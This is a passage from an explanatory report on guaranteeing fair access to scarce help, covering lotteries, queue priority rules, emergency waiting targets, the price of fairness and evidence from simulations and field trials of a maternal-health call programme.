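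A lottery also produces evidence about people who would get no calls under a ranking. Under a ranking or a deadline rule, the clients who get calls differ from those who don't, either in their scores or in how long they have waited. If all 80 Binas have the same chance, the eight who get calls differ from the other 72 only by luck, so the programme can compare the two groups directly. After about 45 weeks and 360 calls, it could estimate the average effect of a call on the next week's engagement to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. (This is an ordinary margin of error, much narrower than the cautious ones in Fair-UCRL.) If the true effect were 0.4 instead of the model's 0.1, the staff would find out within weeks. Where clients have different chances, analysts can correct for this because they know the exact chances.

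### Lotteries near the cut-off

Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery that gives half the places to the people with the highest scores and draws lots for the rest among those closest to the cut-off. They used Swiss records of job seekers, with enough places for a quarter of them. When all the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of the people selected stayed unemployed for at least a year. The partial lottery reduced this figure by only 0.8%.

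They also tried basing the draw on how far different models disagreed. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter, and drew lots for the remaining places among those whom only some put there. With one type of model, this decided 32% of the places by lot and reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. These accuracy figures measure how well the selection found people at risk, not how much the help achieved, so a programme that ranks people by benefit could lose more or less from a lottery.

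In a separate simulation, several decision-makers ranked the same people using slightly different estimates. With at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery that gave up 2% of the expected benefit led to over 20% fewer people being rejected by all of them.

But a lottery near the cut-off sacrifices little benefit partly because it leaves most low-ranked people out. In the programme with 100 clients, ten would be certain of a call, 20 would enter a lottery for the other ten calls, and 70 would have no chance. This kind of lottery reduces the effect of close and doubtful judgements, but only a floor for everyone prevents starvation.

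Drawing lots among several models has a similar limit. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, note that there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose ten people from 25 who are equally qualified, yet a set of equally accurate models may produce few of them. If the data make someone look like a bad prospect, every model may underrate her, in which case choosing a model at random will not help. A floor protects her because it doesn't depend on any model's prediction.

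### Objections to leaving help to chance

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can itself be very unfair. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, the second patient should not get it by luck. Jain and colleagues accept the point and keep very strong and very weak claims out of the draw, but this means people with weak claims lose their guaranteed chance. A phone programme, where less is at stake, can keep that guarantee and still handle emergencies outside the lottery.

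Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that the usual arguments for lotteries justify them in fewer cases than their supporters think. Other critics would use lotteries only to break exact ties. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, rejects that restriction and argues that cut-off scores are sometimes unfair. Restricting lotteries to exact ties is also hard to apply to predictions. Two patients with estimated survival chances of 51% and 49% are not tied, but few models are accurate enough to show which of them is more likely to survive.

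The public may dislike the idea too. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 357 people in the United States what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. In paired choices between possible solutions, respondents chose a human expert 80% of the time and a random choice 28% of the time. They usually preferred keeping the original model to choosing at random. The survey covered conflicting predictions rather than a guaranteed chance of scarce help, and people accepted chance more readily for rewards than for punishments. Still, those running a programme should expect to have to explain its lottery. Leaving the choice to experts would not have the same effect as a lottery because, as Jain and colleagues note, human decisions vary but their errors tend to fall on the same disadvantaged groups.

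The most practical objection to ProbFair is that it sets each client's chance of a call from her typical behaviour and ignores whether she is engaged that week. Asha has a 0.6 chance of a call whether she is listening or has stopped. If the staff used the same 12 calls to reach the lapsed Ashas first, the Ashas as a group would be engaged in about 63% of weeks instead of 61%. Herlihy and colleagues also found a small average loss in their simulations, but an average doesn't show what happens to a client who lapses and then loses several draws in a row.

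A programme can keep the floor and still respond to need by setting new chances every week. It first gives all 100 clients a 0.1 chance of a call, which uses ten calls. It then goes down the current Whittle ranking, raising clients' chances to 1 until it has used the other ten. This makes 11 clients certain of a call, gives the next one a chance of 0.2 and leaves the other 88 at 0.1. Lapsed clients like Asha now come first, which recovers nearly all the lost engagement. Updating the chances weekly makes no difference to Bina, whose index is the same whether or not she is listening. If she lapses, she still has a 0.1 chance that week, so a programme that wants to respond to her lapse has to give her a deadline or let staff call her outside the draw.

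## Guaranteeing waits in a queue

Guarantees about gaps, shares and weekly chances suit a programme whose clients stay on its list. On a helpline or in an emergency department, people arrive at unpredictable times, need help once and may give up before they get it. A guarantee for them has to cover the wait, which depends on both the people already there and those who arrive later.

### One nurse and two kinds of caller

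Suppose one nurse answers a helpline. A call lasts one unit of time on average (say ten minutes). On average, 0.5 urgent and 0.4 routine callers ring per unit, so she is busy 90% of the time. Callers ring at random, and call lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few very long ones.

If the nurse answers callers in order of arrival, the mean wait is 9 units, or an hour and a half. Under strict priority, she answers a routine caller only when no urgent caller is waiting, though she never interrupts a call. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, works out the mean waits by adding up everything a new caller has to wait for:

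- The rest of the present call. The nurse is on a call 90% of the time, and with these call lengths it has one unit left on average, so this adds 0.9 units.
- The callers ahead. If urgent callers wait W1 units on average, 0.5 × W1 of them are waiting at any time, and each takes one unit. Routine callers wait for these and for the 0.4 × W2 routine callers ahead of them.
- For routine callers only, the urgent callers who ring during the wait and go first. There are 0.5 × W2 of them.

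This gives two equations:

W1 = 0.9 + 0.5 × W1, so W1 = 1.8

W2 = 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.4 × W2 + 0.5 × W2, so W2 = 18

In general, let R be the average time left on the present call, and let ρ1 and ρ2 be the shares of the nurse's time that urgent and routine calls need. Then:

W1 = R / (1 − ρ1)

W2 = R / [(1 − ρ1) × (1 − ρ1 − ρ2)]

Strict priority cuts urgent callers' wait from 90 minutes to 18 and doubles routine callers' wait to three hours. There are five urgent callers for every four routine ones, so the average wait is still 90 minutes. The nurse could lower that average by answering short calls first, but if both groups' calls are equally long, giving one group priority only shifts waiting to the other.

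Routine callers are also vulnerable to a rise in urgent calls. The table shows the effect under strict priority when routine calls stay at 0.4 per unit.

| Urgent callers per unit | Urgent callers' mean wait | Routine callers' mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.59 | 2.4 | 241 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | Grows without limit |

The last row uses a version of the formula for overloaded queues from Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*. At 0.6 urgent callers per unit, the two groups together need all of the nurse's time, and every random surge lengthens the routine queue. A manager who watched only urgent waits would see them rise from 18 minutes to 25.

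A rota for a fixed list of clients can commit every available call and still stay within its maximum gap, but a queue needs slack, because the nurse can't save unused time from a quiet hour for a busy one. The less slack there is, the more each extra arrival lengthens the wait. In Odoni's example of a runway that can handle 48 aircraft an hour, 1% more traffic lengthens the mean wait by 3% when 30 aircraft use it each hour, and by 19% when 45 do.

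Real callers do not wait forever, so some hang up when the queue is overloaded. If urgent callers arrive at a rate of 0.7 per unit of time and routine callers at 0.4, the nurse can answer only 0.3 routine callers per unit, and at least a quarter of them must leave without help. The mean wait of the callers she answers may still look tolerable, because it excludes many of the longest waits, which end when the caller hangs up. A service that promises a wait therefore has to count the people who gave up.

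### Reserving some of the nurse's time

The simplest protection is to reserve a share of service for each group. Weighted fair queueing, a method from computer networks, guarantees each group a share of the server's time while anyone in that group is waiting, and gives any unused share to the other groups. The nurse can approximate this by taking her next call from the group furthest behind its share.

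Suppose the helpline reserves 45% of the nurse's time for routine callers. They need only 40%, so their queue won't grow without limit, however many urgent callers ring. At worst, they wait as if they had a slower nurse to themselves, with a mean wait of roughly 20 units. The reservation also lets the helpline tell a routine caller how long she may wait. If nine routine callers are ahead of her and the nurse answers them in order, they should take about 9/0.45 = 20 units at most, and later callers can't lengthen that.

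But the reservation does not add capacity. With 0.6 urgent callers per unit, routine calls take 40% of the nurse's time and urgent calls need all of the remaining 60%, so urgent callers' waits now grow without limit. The helpline might prefer to reserve only 30% for routine callers. Urgent waits then stay limited, and the nurse still serves at least 0.3 routine callers per unit, although routine waits grow until some people give up. The reservation guarantees a rate of service for routine callers as a group. It guarantees a wait only if they join the queue no faster than that rate.

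A lottery can also share out the nurse's time. *Waiting times in queues with relative priorities* (2007) models a queue in which each waiting customer's chance of being served next is proportional to their group's weight. If urgent callers have a weight of 4 and routine callers a weight of 1, and three urgent and eight routine callers are waiting, each routine caller has a 5% chance of being next. If 18 urgent callers are waiting instead of three, that chance falls to 1.25%. Everyone waiting always has some chance of being next, but no minimum chance is guaranteed.

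### Priority that grows with waiting

In 1964, the computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock proposed letting everyone gain priority as they wait, with urgent customers gaining it faster. When the server becomes free, the customer with the most priority goes next. *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue* (Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins, 2013) extended the analysis from average waits to the full distribution of waits, because health services usually set targets for the share of patients seen within a certain time.

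Suppose urgent callers gain one point per unit of time they wait and routine callers gain half a point. A routine caller who has waited six units has three points, so she goes ahead of any urgent caller who has waited less than three units. Only urgent callers who ring during the first half of her wait can overtake her.

This also gives her mean wait, W2. When she rings, the nurse has 9 units of work ahead of her on average, and the urgent callers who overtake her add another 0.5 × 0.5 × W2 units. So W2 = 9 + 0.25 × W2, which gives 12. Other rates produce a different compromise between the callers' waits.

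| Rule | Urgent callers' mean wait | Routine callers' mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 9 | 9 |
| Routine callers gain priority half as fast | 6.6 | 12 |
| Routine callers gain priority a quarter as fast | 4.7 | 14.4 |
| Strict priority | 1.8 | 18 |

*Average Waiting Times in the Two-Class M/G/1 Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (Bilodeau and Stanford, 2020) derives the mean waits for a queue in which low-priority customers start to gain priority only after a set delay. On a quiet day this works almost like strict priority, and the protection for low-priority customers starts when waits become long.

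In all these versions, every routine caller who stays on the line eventually gets an answer, because only a limited number of urgent callers can overtake her. But the rule doesn't guarantee how long she will wait. If 0.7 urgent and 0.4 routine callers ring per unit of time and nobody gives up, both groups' waits keep growing, with urgent callers waiting about half as long as routine ones. Under strict priority, the urgent callers' waits would not keep growing. A service that adopts growing priority therefore has to accept that an overload will delay its most urgent cases too.

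An example from Stanford and colleagues shows how little room there may be. Canadian triage guidelines ask emergency departments to start treating 85% of "less urgent" patients within one hour and 80% of "not urgent" patients within two. In the example, one clinician treats both groups, a patient from each arrives every 25 minutes on average, and treatment takes ten minutes. If the clinician treated patients in order of arrival, 76% of the less urgent group would be seen within an hour, which misses the first target, and 93% of the not urgent group would be seen within two hours. The clinician can meet both targets by letting not urgent patients gain priority at any rate up to almost half that of less urgent patients.

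If arrivals rise by 12.5%, no rate meets both targets. The clinician is then busy 90% of the time, and even treating patients in order of arrival would get only 73% of the not urgent group seen within two hours. Giving the less urgent group any priority over the not urgent group lowers that figure.

### A hard limit on the wait

A third protection is to promise that nobody waits longer than a stated time, and to move people to the front as they approach that limit. This resembles a maximum gap for a fixed list, but the staff can't count deadlines in advance because they don't know who will arrive. Even if the nurse answers everyone in order, 4.5% of callers wait more than 30 time units, although the mean wait is 9. To bring this below 1%, the arrival rate would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.85 callers per time unit.

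Spare capacity can't eliminate the risk that someone waits longer than the limit, because a run of long calls can always happen. A service can make the limit absolute only by calling in extra staff whenever a wait is about to exceed it, or by turning people away before promising them anything. Most public targets, including the Canadian guidelines, instead allow a small percentage of waits to exceed the limit.

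England's target for emergency departments is the best-studied example. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and the government lowered this to 95% in November 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, while its average income from an emergency patient was $140. Computer systems tracked the time since each patient's arrival and alerted doctors as the limit approached.

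Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no comparison group, because the target covered every hospital, and no systematic records of waits from before it began. But they found a large spike in the number of patients leaving just before the four-hour mark, which did not appear in data from a large American hospital. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers leaving before three hours and after six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how many would have left at each point in between without the limit.

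By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who left before the limit only because of the target left 59 minutes earlier on average. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, and deaths within a year, which were more numerous, fell by 3%. The version published in 2023 reports the same main figures.

The estimate for deaths needs a further assumption, because the patients doctors hurried through might have been healthier than those who stayed past four hours. Gruber and colleagues assume that the two groups were alike after allowing for how long each patient would otherwise have stayed. Their checks on age and other characteristics support this but can't rule out differences that hospitals did not record.

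The limit also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients. They apparently admitted some patients just to meet the limit, since these patients received little treatment on the ward. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. The extra admissions could explain the lower death rate, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The effect on deaths varied with the severity of patients' conditions, as did the reduction in waits. The effect on deaths did not vary with how full the wards were, although the number of extra admissions did. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths.

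The study estimates what the four-hour limit added in departments that already had the staff, computers and routines introduced with the target. It does not measure the effect of introducing the whole policy, and the result for deaths can't be applied to a service where waiting is unpleasant but not dangerous.

The spike also shows how a single limit affects which patients doctors attend to. When many patients were close to four hours, doctors moved effort towards them and away from new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours. New arrivals with shorter expected stays did not lose out. Hospitals may also have altered some recorded times, but by the study's estimate this affected less than 1% of records. The fine was the same whether a patient stayed five hours or twelve, so it gave hospitals no reason to hurry once a patient was late. A second, later limit would protect patients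 who had already passed the first.

Evidence from other countries is less clear. New Zealand set a six-hour target in 2009, and hospitals had largely met it by 2012. But Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues point to research suggesting that hospitals can meet such targets without shortening stays overall. An Australian study of 16 hospitals found that a four-hour rule reduced crowding, but according to the website Open Forum, the rule's effect on deaths within 30 days remained unsettled.

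### Head starts

Staff can avoid a last-minute rush by ordering the whole queue by deadline from the beginning. If the wait limit is ten units shorter for urgent callers than for routine callers, the nurse subtracts ten from each urgent caller's arrival time and answers whoever then has the earliest time.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, use head starts to schedule requests to a language model, where a few long answers can hold up many short ones. Their software can't tell how long an answer will be, so it gives each request a head start that shrinks as the answer gets longer. They also bound how far this can delay any request:

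delay with head starts ≤ delay in order of arrival + crossing work

Crossing work is work that arrives after a request but is served before it. The published argument is approximate and leaves out some terms that hardly affect very long delays.

For the nurse, a similar bound is exact. If urgent callers have a ten-unit head start, a routine caller waits for everyone who was there when she rang, as she would in order of arrival, and for urgent callers who ring during the next ten units. On average, five ring in that time, so her mean wait can't exceed 9 + 5 = 14 units. The extra delay is random but exceeds 15 units less than 1% of the time. Urgent callers never wait longer than they would have in order of arrival, because nobody who rings later can pass them.

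The size of a head start matters more than it might seem. Yu and Scully (2024), in *Strongly Tail-Optimal Scheduling in the Light-Tailed M/G/1*, whose method the language-model scheduler adapts, looked for the rule that makes extremely long delays as rare as possible. Always putting the shortest job first makes them more common than serving jobs in order of arrival, because a long job can keep losing its place. Yu and Scully prove that if the server knows each job's length, s, the best head start is:

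head start = (1/γ) × log[1 / (1 − e^(−γs))]

Here γ is the rate at which longer delays become less likely when the server takes jobs in order of arrival, and for the nurse it is 0.1. A call of average length then gets a head start of 23.5 units and a call three times as long gets 13.5, so the shorter call goes first if it arrives less than ten units later. The formula depends only on a call's length. A helpline would set head starts by urgency, which would change who benefits, but the delay would still be limited for the same reason.

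Li, Chen and colleagues' proof that large amounts of crossing work are rare assumes one server, random arrivals at a steady rate below capacity, and job lengths that are seldom extreme. They acknowledge that language-model servers break some of these assumptions, for example by handling many requests at once. They tested for starvation with 90% short and 10% long requests on a system running at about 99% of capacity. Long requests took 88.5 seconds on average both with head starts and under a standard scheduler. The slowest took 246 seconds with head starts and 206 under the standard scheduler. But no long requests starved under the shortest-first rules either, so the test doesn't show that the head starts prevented starvation.

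Several things would have to be true for the bound to protect people:

- Waiting must not create work. A computer request takes as much processing after an hour as it did at first, but a patient who gets worse while waiting may need a longer call, which delays everyone behind her.
- The service must have enough capacity. In an overloaded queue, waits in order of arrival grow without limit, and a bound on the extra delay is then no comfort.
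- Staff must know each person's head start when she joins the queue. The language-model scheduler can pause a request that turns out to be long, but a nurse can't put a caller aside halfway through. Yu and Scully's analysis also covers head starts based on a known category, without interruptions.
- Head starts must stay fixed and limited. If staff can relabel callers as urgent, many more people may overtake a routine caller than the bound allows for.

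A helpline with several nurses would also need a new proof. Li, Chen and colleagues expect their result to extend to several servers but have not shown that it does.

### Sending some people to an AI

A service can also shorten its queue by sending some people elsewhere. In *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, Hu, Li and Wager (2026) model a customer-support platform with a limited queue for human agents and an AI channel that can take any number of users. Users see the expected wait for a human before they decide whether to ask for help. The platform then chooses a channel for each user who asks, aiming to maximize customer satisfaction per hour.

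A simple rule would send everyone to a human who would be more satisfied with one, given the current wait. That is wasteful, because each person who joins the queue lengthens the wait for those who come later and puts some of them off asking at all. Hu and colleagues prove that the best rule compares the person's own gain with this cost to others:

send to a human only if predicted gain from a human > cost to later users

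Adding a person to the queue for a human lowers later users' satisfaction by an amount that depends on how many people are already waiting. Suppose that with two people in the queue, adding one more would lower it by 1.5 points in total. The platform sends a user who would gain 2 points from a human rather than the AI to a human. It sends a user who would gain only 1.2 points to the AI, even though she would be better off with a human.

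In the simulation, a user's gain from seeing a human is (7 − K) × |A| + 3 × B, where K is the number of people waiting, A is a random characteristic of the user, and B, also random, describes how much the user's type of problem benefits from human judgement. Users with a large |A| gain a lot when the queue is short but lose from joining it when more than seven people are waiting. When the queue is short, almost two users arrive in the time it takes to serve one, so the human agents could never see everyone. Compared with the simple rule, the best rule is strictest when few people are waiting. It turns away users with small gains to keep the queue short for people who would gain more.

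This rule in effect reserves human time for the users with the highest predicted gains and gives the others no claim to any. Under the simulation's formula, about 13% of users gain nothing from a human even when nobody is waiting, so the rule always sends them to the AI. Many others would gain something, but not enough to be sent to a human. The 13% figure depends on invented user characteristics and is a poor guide to real customers, but the exclusion follows from the rule itself. A user's earlier attempts to get help can raise her predicted gain only if the platform includes them in its predictions. In the model, nobody moves from the AI to the human queue after a failed conversation.

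A small lottery would give the excluded users some chance of reaching a human agent and, as with low-ranked clients in a phone programme, would help to show whether the predictions underrate them. Giving a 10% chance to everyone the platform would otherwise send to the AI would take roughly a tenth of the human agents' time. Later users would lose more because the agents would have less time left for them.

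## Measuring what a guarantee costs

A guarantee moves some calls away from the people the ranking would have picked, and the programme usually loses some benefit as a result. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, proposed a standard measure of the loss:

price of fairness = (best possible total − total under the fairness rule) / best possible total

The programme has 20 clients like Asha, 80 like Bina and a floor of 0.1 calls a week per client. With no calls, 20 of the 100 clients would be engaged in an average week. If the ranking assigns all 20 calls, 32.7 are engaged. The floor moves eight calls a week from clients like Asha to clients like Bina, and each moved call loses 0.3 engaged weeks, so the average falls by 2.4, to 30.3.

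The percentage lost to the guarantee depends on what the programme counts as the total. A loss of 2.4 engaged weeks is 7% of all engaged weeks but 19% of the 12.7 that the calls added. The second figure is more useful for deciding how to use staff time, because 20 clients would have been engaged without the calls.

### Worst-case bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how high the price can go under two well-known fairness rules. Max-min fairness raises the benefit of the worst-off person as far as possible, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. It measures each person's benefit as a share of the most she could get. Proportional fairness moves resources from one person to another whenever the gainer's benefit rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. If n people could each get the same benefit at best, the price is at most:

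proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1) / n

max-min fairness: 1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

| People | Highest price of proportional fairness | Highest price of max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The max-min bound is exact for any number of people, and the proportional bound is exact when that number is a perfect square, such as 100. For two people, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the proportional bound from 8.6% to 6.7%. It also shows that when people's best possible benefits differ, the bound is highest if one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

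These figures describe the worst case for each problem size, so they are a poor guide to any particular programme. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a communication line made of 50 links in a row. Fifty short connections use one link each, and 49 long ones use all 50. The highest total, 50 units of traffic, comes from giving each short connection a whole link and the long ones nothing. Max-min fairness gives each of the 99 connections a fiftieth of a link's capacity, which carries only 1.98 units in total. The loss is large because a long connection uses 50 times as much capacity as a short one for the same benefit.

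A phone programme has no clients like that, since every call takes one place on the list. Sharing its calls equally therefore loses benefit only if some calls do more good than others. For the Ashas and Binas, proportional fairness would give everyone an average of one call every five weeks and lose about half the benefit of the calls. Max-min fairness would lose 53%. The bounds that Bertsimas and colleagues give for people with unequal best benefits would allow losses of up to 94% and 98% respectively.

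Neither rule is a floor, either, because both govern the whole allocation.

The bounds can also be too low, because they assume that people can share the benefit, at least by drawing lots. Suppose two patients need the same course of treatment, and half a course does almost nothing. If the clinic has one course and splits it between them, it loses nearly all the benefit, even with only two people.

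### The shadow price of a floor

Someone choosing between floors of 0.10 and 0.11 needs to know what the extra 0.01 would lose. Economists call this rate of loss a shadow price. For a small increase δ in a floor ℓ:

shadow price = [benefit with floor ℓ − benefit with floor (ℓ + δ)] / δ

In the example, raising everyone's floor by 0.01 moves 0.8 calls a week from the Ashas to the Binas. At first the Ashas lose only calls they would have received while engaged, which are worth 0.5 engaged weeks each. A call to a Bina is worth 0.2, so the net loss is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.24 engaged weeks a week. Once the floor passes about 0.14, the Ashas have no such calls left, and further increases take calls from Ashas who have lapsed. Those calls are worth 0.8 each, so the net loss doubles to 0.48.

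The shadow price rises because a good plan gives up its least valuable calls first. When the guarantee is an average share, the shadow price can never fall as the floor rises. Suppose the programme spends one long period on its best plan with no floor and an equally long period on its best plan for a floor of 0.2 calls a week. Everyone then averages at least 0.1 calls a week, and the average loss is half the loss under the 0.2 floor. The best plan for a floor of 0.1 can't lose more than this, so raising the floor from 0 to 0.1 never adds more loss than raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

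The same reasoning gives a quick upper estimate. A programme could keep a common floor by following a rota for a share of the time equal to the committed share, and the ranking for the rest. The best plan does at least as well, so:

loss from the floor ≤ committed share × loss under a full rota

In the example, a full rota loses 51% of the benefit. A floor of 0.1 commits half the budget, so it can lose at most about half as much, or 25%, and it actually lost 19%. The estimate covers only long-run averages. A maximum gap between calls may lose more, because it also restricts when the calls happen.

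Each client's floor also has its own shadow price. Asha's is zero, because she gets more than 0.1 calls a week anyway. A linear programme like the one Wang and colleagues use for minimum shares gives these prices along with the plan, so staff can see whose floors account for the loss.

### The ProbFair experiment

Herlihy and colleagues measured how much floors lower performance in a simulation with 100 clients, 20 calls a round and 180 rounds, which they ran 100 times. They scored making no calls as 0% and the Whittle ranking without a floor as 100%. They compared ProbFair, which gives each client a fixed chance of a call in every round, with the First, Last and Random rotation rules, which reserve some rounds in each block for people not yet called. They matched the guarantees so that each client could expect at least 10, 18 or 30 calls. An equal split would give each client 36.

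| Guarantee | Committed share | ProbFair | First | Last | Random | Part ranking, part rota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0.056, or one call per 18 rounds | 28% | 88.7% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Chance of 0.1, or one call per 10 rounds | 50% | 80.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| Chance of 0.167, or one call per 6 rounds | 83% | 66.1% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 64.1% |

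Two simpler policies commit the whole budget to equal service. Round robin kept 57.0% of the benefit, and choosing 20 clients at random in each round kept 50.0%. The margins of error for all the simulated figures are below 0.4 percentage points, but they cover only variation between runs, not the chance that real clients behave differently from simulated ones.

Committing half the budget to guaranteed calls reduced the benefit by only 18% to 23%, because those calls still do some good and some of them go to people the ranking would have called anyway.

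The last column of the table applies the upper estimate for a floor, using round robin's loss of 43%. It shows roughly what a programme would keep by following the ranking for part of the 180 rounds and a rota for the rest. First did slightly worse than this estimate at every floor, and ProbFair did only 0.7 to 2.3 points better. A programme still has good reason to prefer these two methods, since a client could go months without a call under the crude mixture. But their advantage is mostly more regular service, with little or no extra benefit preserved.

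Herlihy and colleagues also measured how far each policy's calls were from an equal split, with the ranking's distance set at 100%. ProbFair's distance was 82%, 60% and 24% at the three floors. The rotation rules were more even, at 70–74%, 49–53% and 19–20%. At the two lower floors, the Random rule beat ProbFair on both benefit and evenness, but Random doesn't give every client a chance of a call in every round.

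Random choice lost more than round robin, although both give everyone the same average number of calls. This is probably because random choice calls some people twice in quick succession and leaves others waiting. A programme that wants completely equal service should therefore use round robin.

ProbFair's results also show the shadow price rising. With 100 clients, each increase of 0.01 in the floor guarantees one more call a week.

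| Increase in floor | Benefit lost for each 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.056 | 1.6 points |
| 0.056 to 0.1 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 to 0.167 | 2.2 points |
| 0.167 to 0.2 | 4.8 points |

The last row uses the result for random choice, because with a floor of 0.2 ProbFair has to give everyone the same chance. As the floor nears that level, the only calls left to take away are the ones that do the most good, so a programme that stops just short of the highest possible floor can keep much more of its benefit.

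The first row starts from a separate run in which ProbFair had no floor and kept 97.4%. It lost the other 2.6% because it ignores each person's current state. With a floor of 0.1, ProbFair lost 19.2% in total. If ignoring people's states again accounted for 2.6 points, the floor accounted for the other 16.6. This split is approximate because a higher floor leaves fewer calls that can be timed well.

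The result for a floor of 0.1 changed little when Herlihy and colleagues varied the mix of clients. They tried ten groups of invented clients and ten based on sleep apnoea patients, with the share of people with unfavourable behaviour ranging from none to all. ProbFair kept an average of 80.7% of the benefit in the invented groups and 79.8% in the groups based on patients. A reasonable first guess is therefore that a floor that commits half the budget loses about a fifth of the benefit, if the software predicts people's behaviour well.

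### An index that penalises bad outcomes

The same experiment tested soft fairness, which rewards more even service without guaranteeing any. A "risk-aware" index from earlier research replaces the ordinary reward with −e^(20(1 − b)), where b is the estimated chance that a person is in the good state. The penalty rises steeply as b falls, and at b = 0.2 it is more than 160,000 times the penalty at b = 0.8.

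The risk-aware index kept 85.1% of the benefit, but its calls were still 96% as far from an equal split as the ranking's. ProbFair with a floor of 0.056 kept more benefit and spread the calls more evenly. The risk-aware index's calls probably stayed uneven because the penalty still directs them to people whose estimates will rise most. A call hardly raises Bina's estimate, so even a large penalty on her poor state does little to raise her priority. The index may have reduced the number of people in very bad states, but call counts don't measure that. A programme still can't rely on it to give everyone some calls.

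### The first Indian trial

Simulations depend on assumptions about how people respond to calls, so field evidence matters more. The best available comes from the seven-week trial by Mate and colleagues that led to SAHELI. They randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of nearly equal size. Women were selected for calls by index in one group and by order of enrolment in another, while those in the third got a call only if they requested one.

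Engagement usually declines over time, so the researchers counted how many engaged weeks each group lost compared with its starting level. They called these losses engagement drops.

| Comparison | Drops prevented | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index against no calls | 622 of 1,944 | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Round robin against no calls | 101 of 1,944 | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Index against round robin | 521 of 1,843 | 28.3% | 0.098 |

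The last row is the one that bears on the cost of equal service. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would still appear about one time in ten. Mate and colleagues describe it as significant at the 10% level, but it misses the usual 5% threshold. The p-value implies a 95% range that runs from about 100 fewer drops prevented by the index to about 1,100 more. (The published regression coefficient for this comparison, −0.0068, is a tenth of what the counts imply, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.)

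If the results are taken at face value, round robin lost 84% of the benefit of the calls, about twice the loss in the simulation. But the difference of 521 was about 2% of all the weeks in which women in either group were engaged. Both percentages are correct, so supporters of the rota could quote the 2% and critics the 84%.

The women chosen by the index also seemed more likely to come back. Of the unengaged women called in the first week, 31.2% of those chosen by the index were engaged by the seventh week, compared with 13.7% of those chosen by round robin. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a call, because some of the women chosen by the index might have returned without one.

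The trial can't show how much a floor would reduce the programme's benefit, because it tested only the two extremes. If half the calls had followed each method and the effects had simply added up, the programme would have prevented about 361 drops, or 58% of the index's total. The real figure could be higher, since the highest-ranked calls would still have been made, but nobody has tested this.

The trial also did not test a completed rota. At about 225 calls a week, reaching all 7,668 women in a group would have taken 34 weeks, but the trial lasted seven. It therefore compared the women ranked highest with those who had enrolled first, and was too short to show what regular contact achieves.

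One reason for the wide range is that about four-fifths of the women in both groups never got a call. Their outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the calls, which adds noise to the averages. Another difficulty is that participants compete for the same limited budget, so one person's outcome depends on who else is in her group. Mate, Wilder and colleagues describe this problem in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023). They propose analysing the finished trial as if some participants had been in the other group, wherever the outcome of the altered trial can still be worked out. Averaging over these reassignments makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) offers another estimator for the same kind of trial, along with matching statistical tests. A programme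 that plans to test a floor should choose such a method before it starts, because the difference between a floor and the ranking will probably be smaller than the difference that was hard to measure in this trial.

### Two ways to train the same policy

Verma and colleagues report a later trial with 9,000 women in three equal groups. One group got no calls from staff. In the other two, staff called 300 women a week for six weeks, chosen using a Whittle index. The researchers had trained the prediction models differently for these two groups.

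The first model learned to predict women's behaviour as accurately as possible, and the software then calculated indexes from its predictions. The second used decision-focused learning, which adjusts a model to maximise the engagement that the resulting calls would have produced, judging by past records. This favours accuracy near the cut-off, where even a small error can change who gets a call. Errors about women far below the cut-off can be harmless.

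The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Calls based on the first model prevented 181 of them, or 10%, and calls based on the second prevented 560, or 31%. Better training tripled the number of drops prevented, with the same number of calls and the same kind of ranking.

How much benefit a guarantee sacrifices therefore depends on how good the ranking is. The first model prevented about 0.10 drops per call and the second about 0.31, compared with 0.06 for round robin in the earlier trial. On these figures, moving a call from the ranking to round robin would prevent 0.04 fewer drops under the first model and 0.25 fewer under the second. The comparison is rough because the trials involved different women and the round-robin estimate is very uncertain. But it suggests that a programme with a mediocre model loses little by guaranteeing service, and that the loss will grow as its predictions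 improve.

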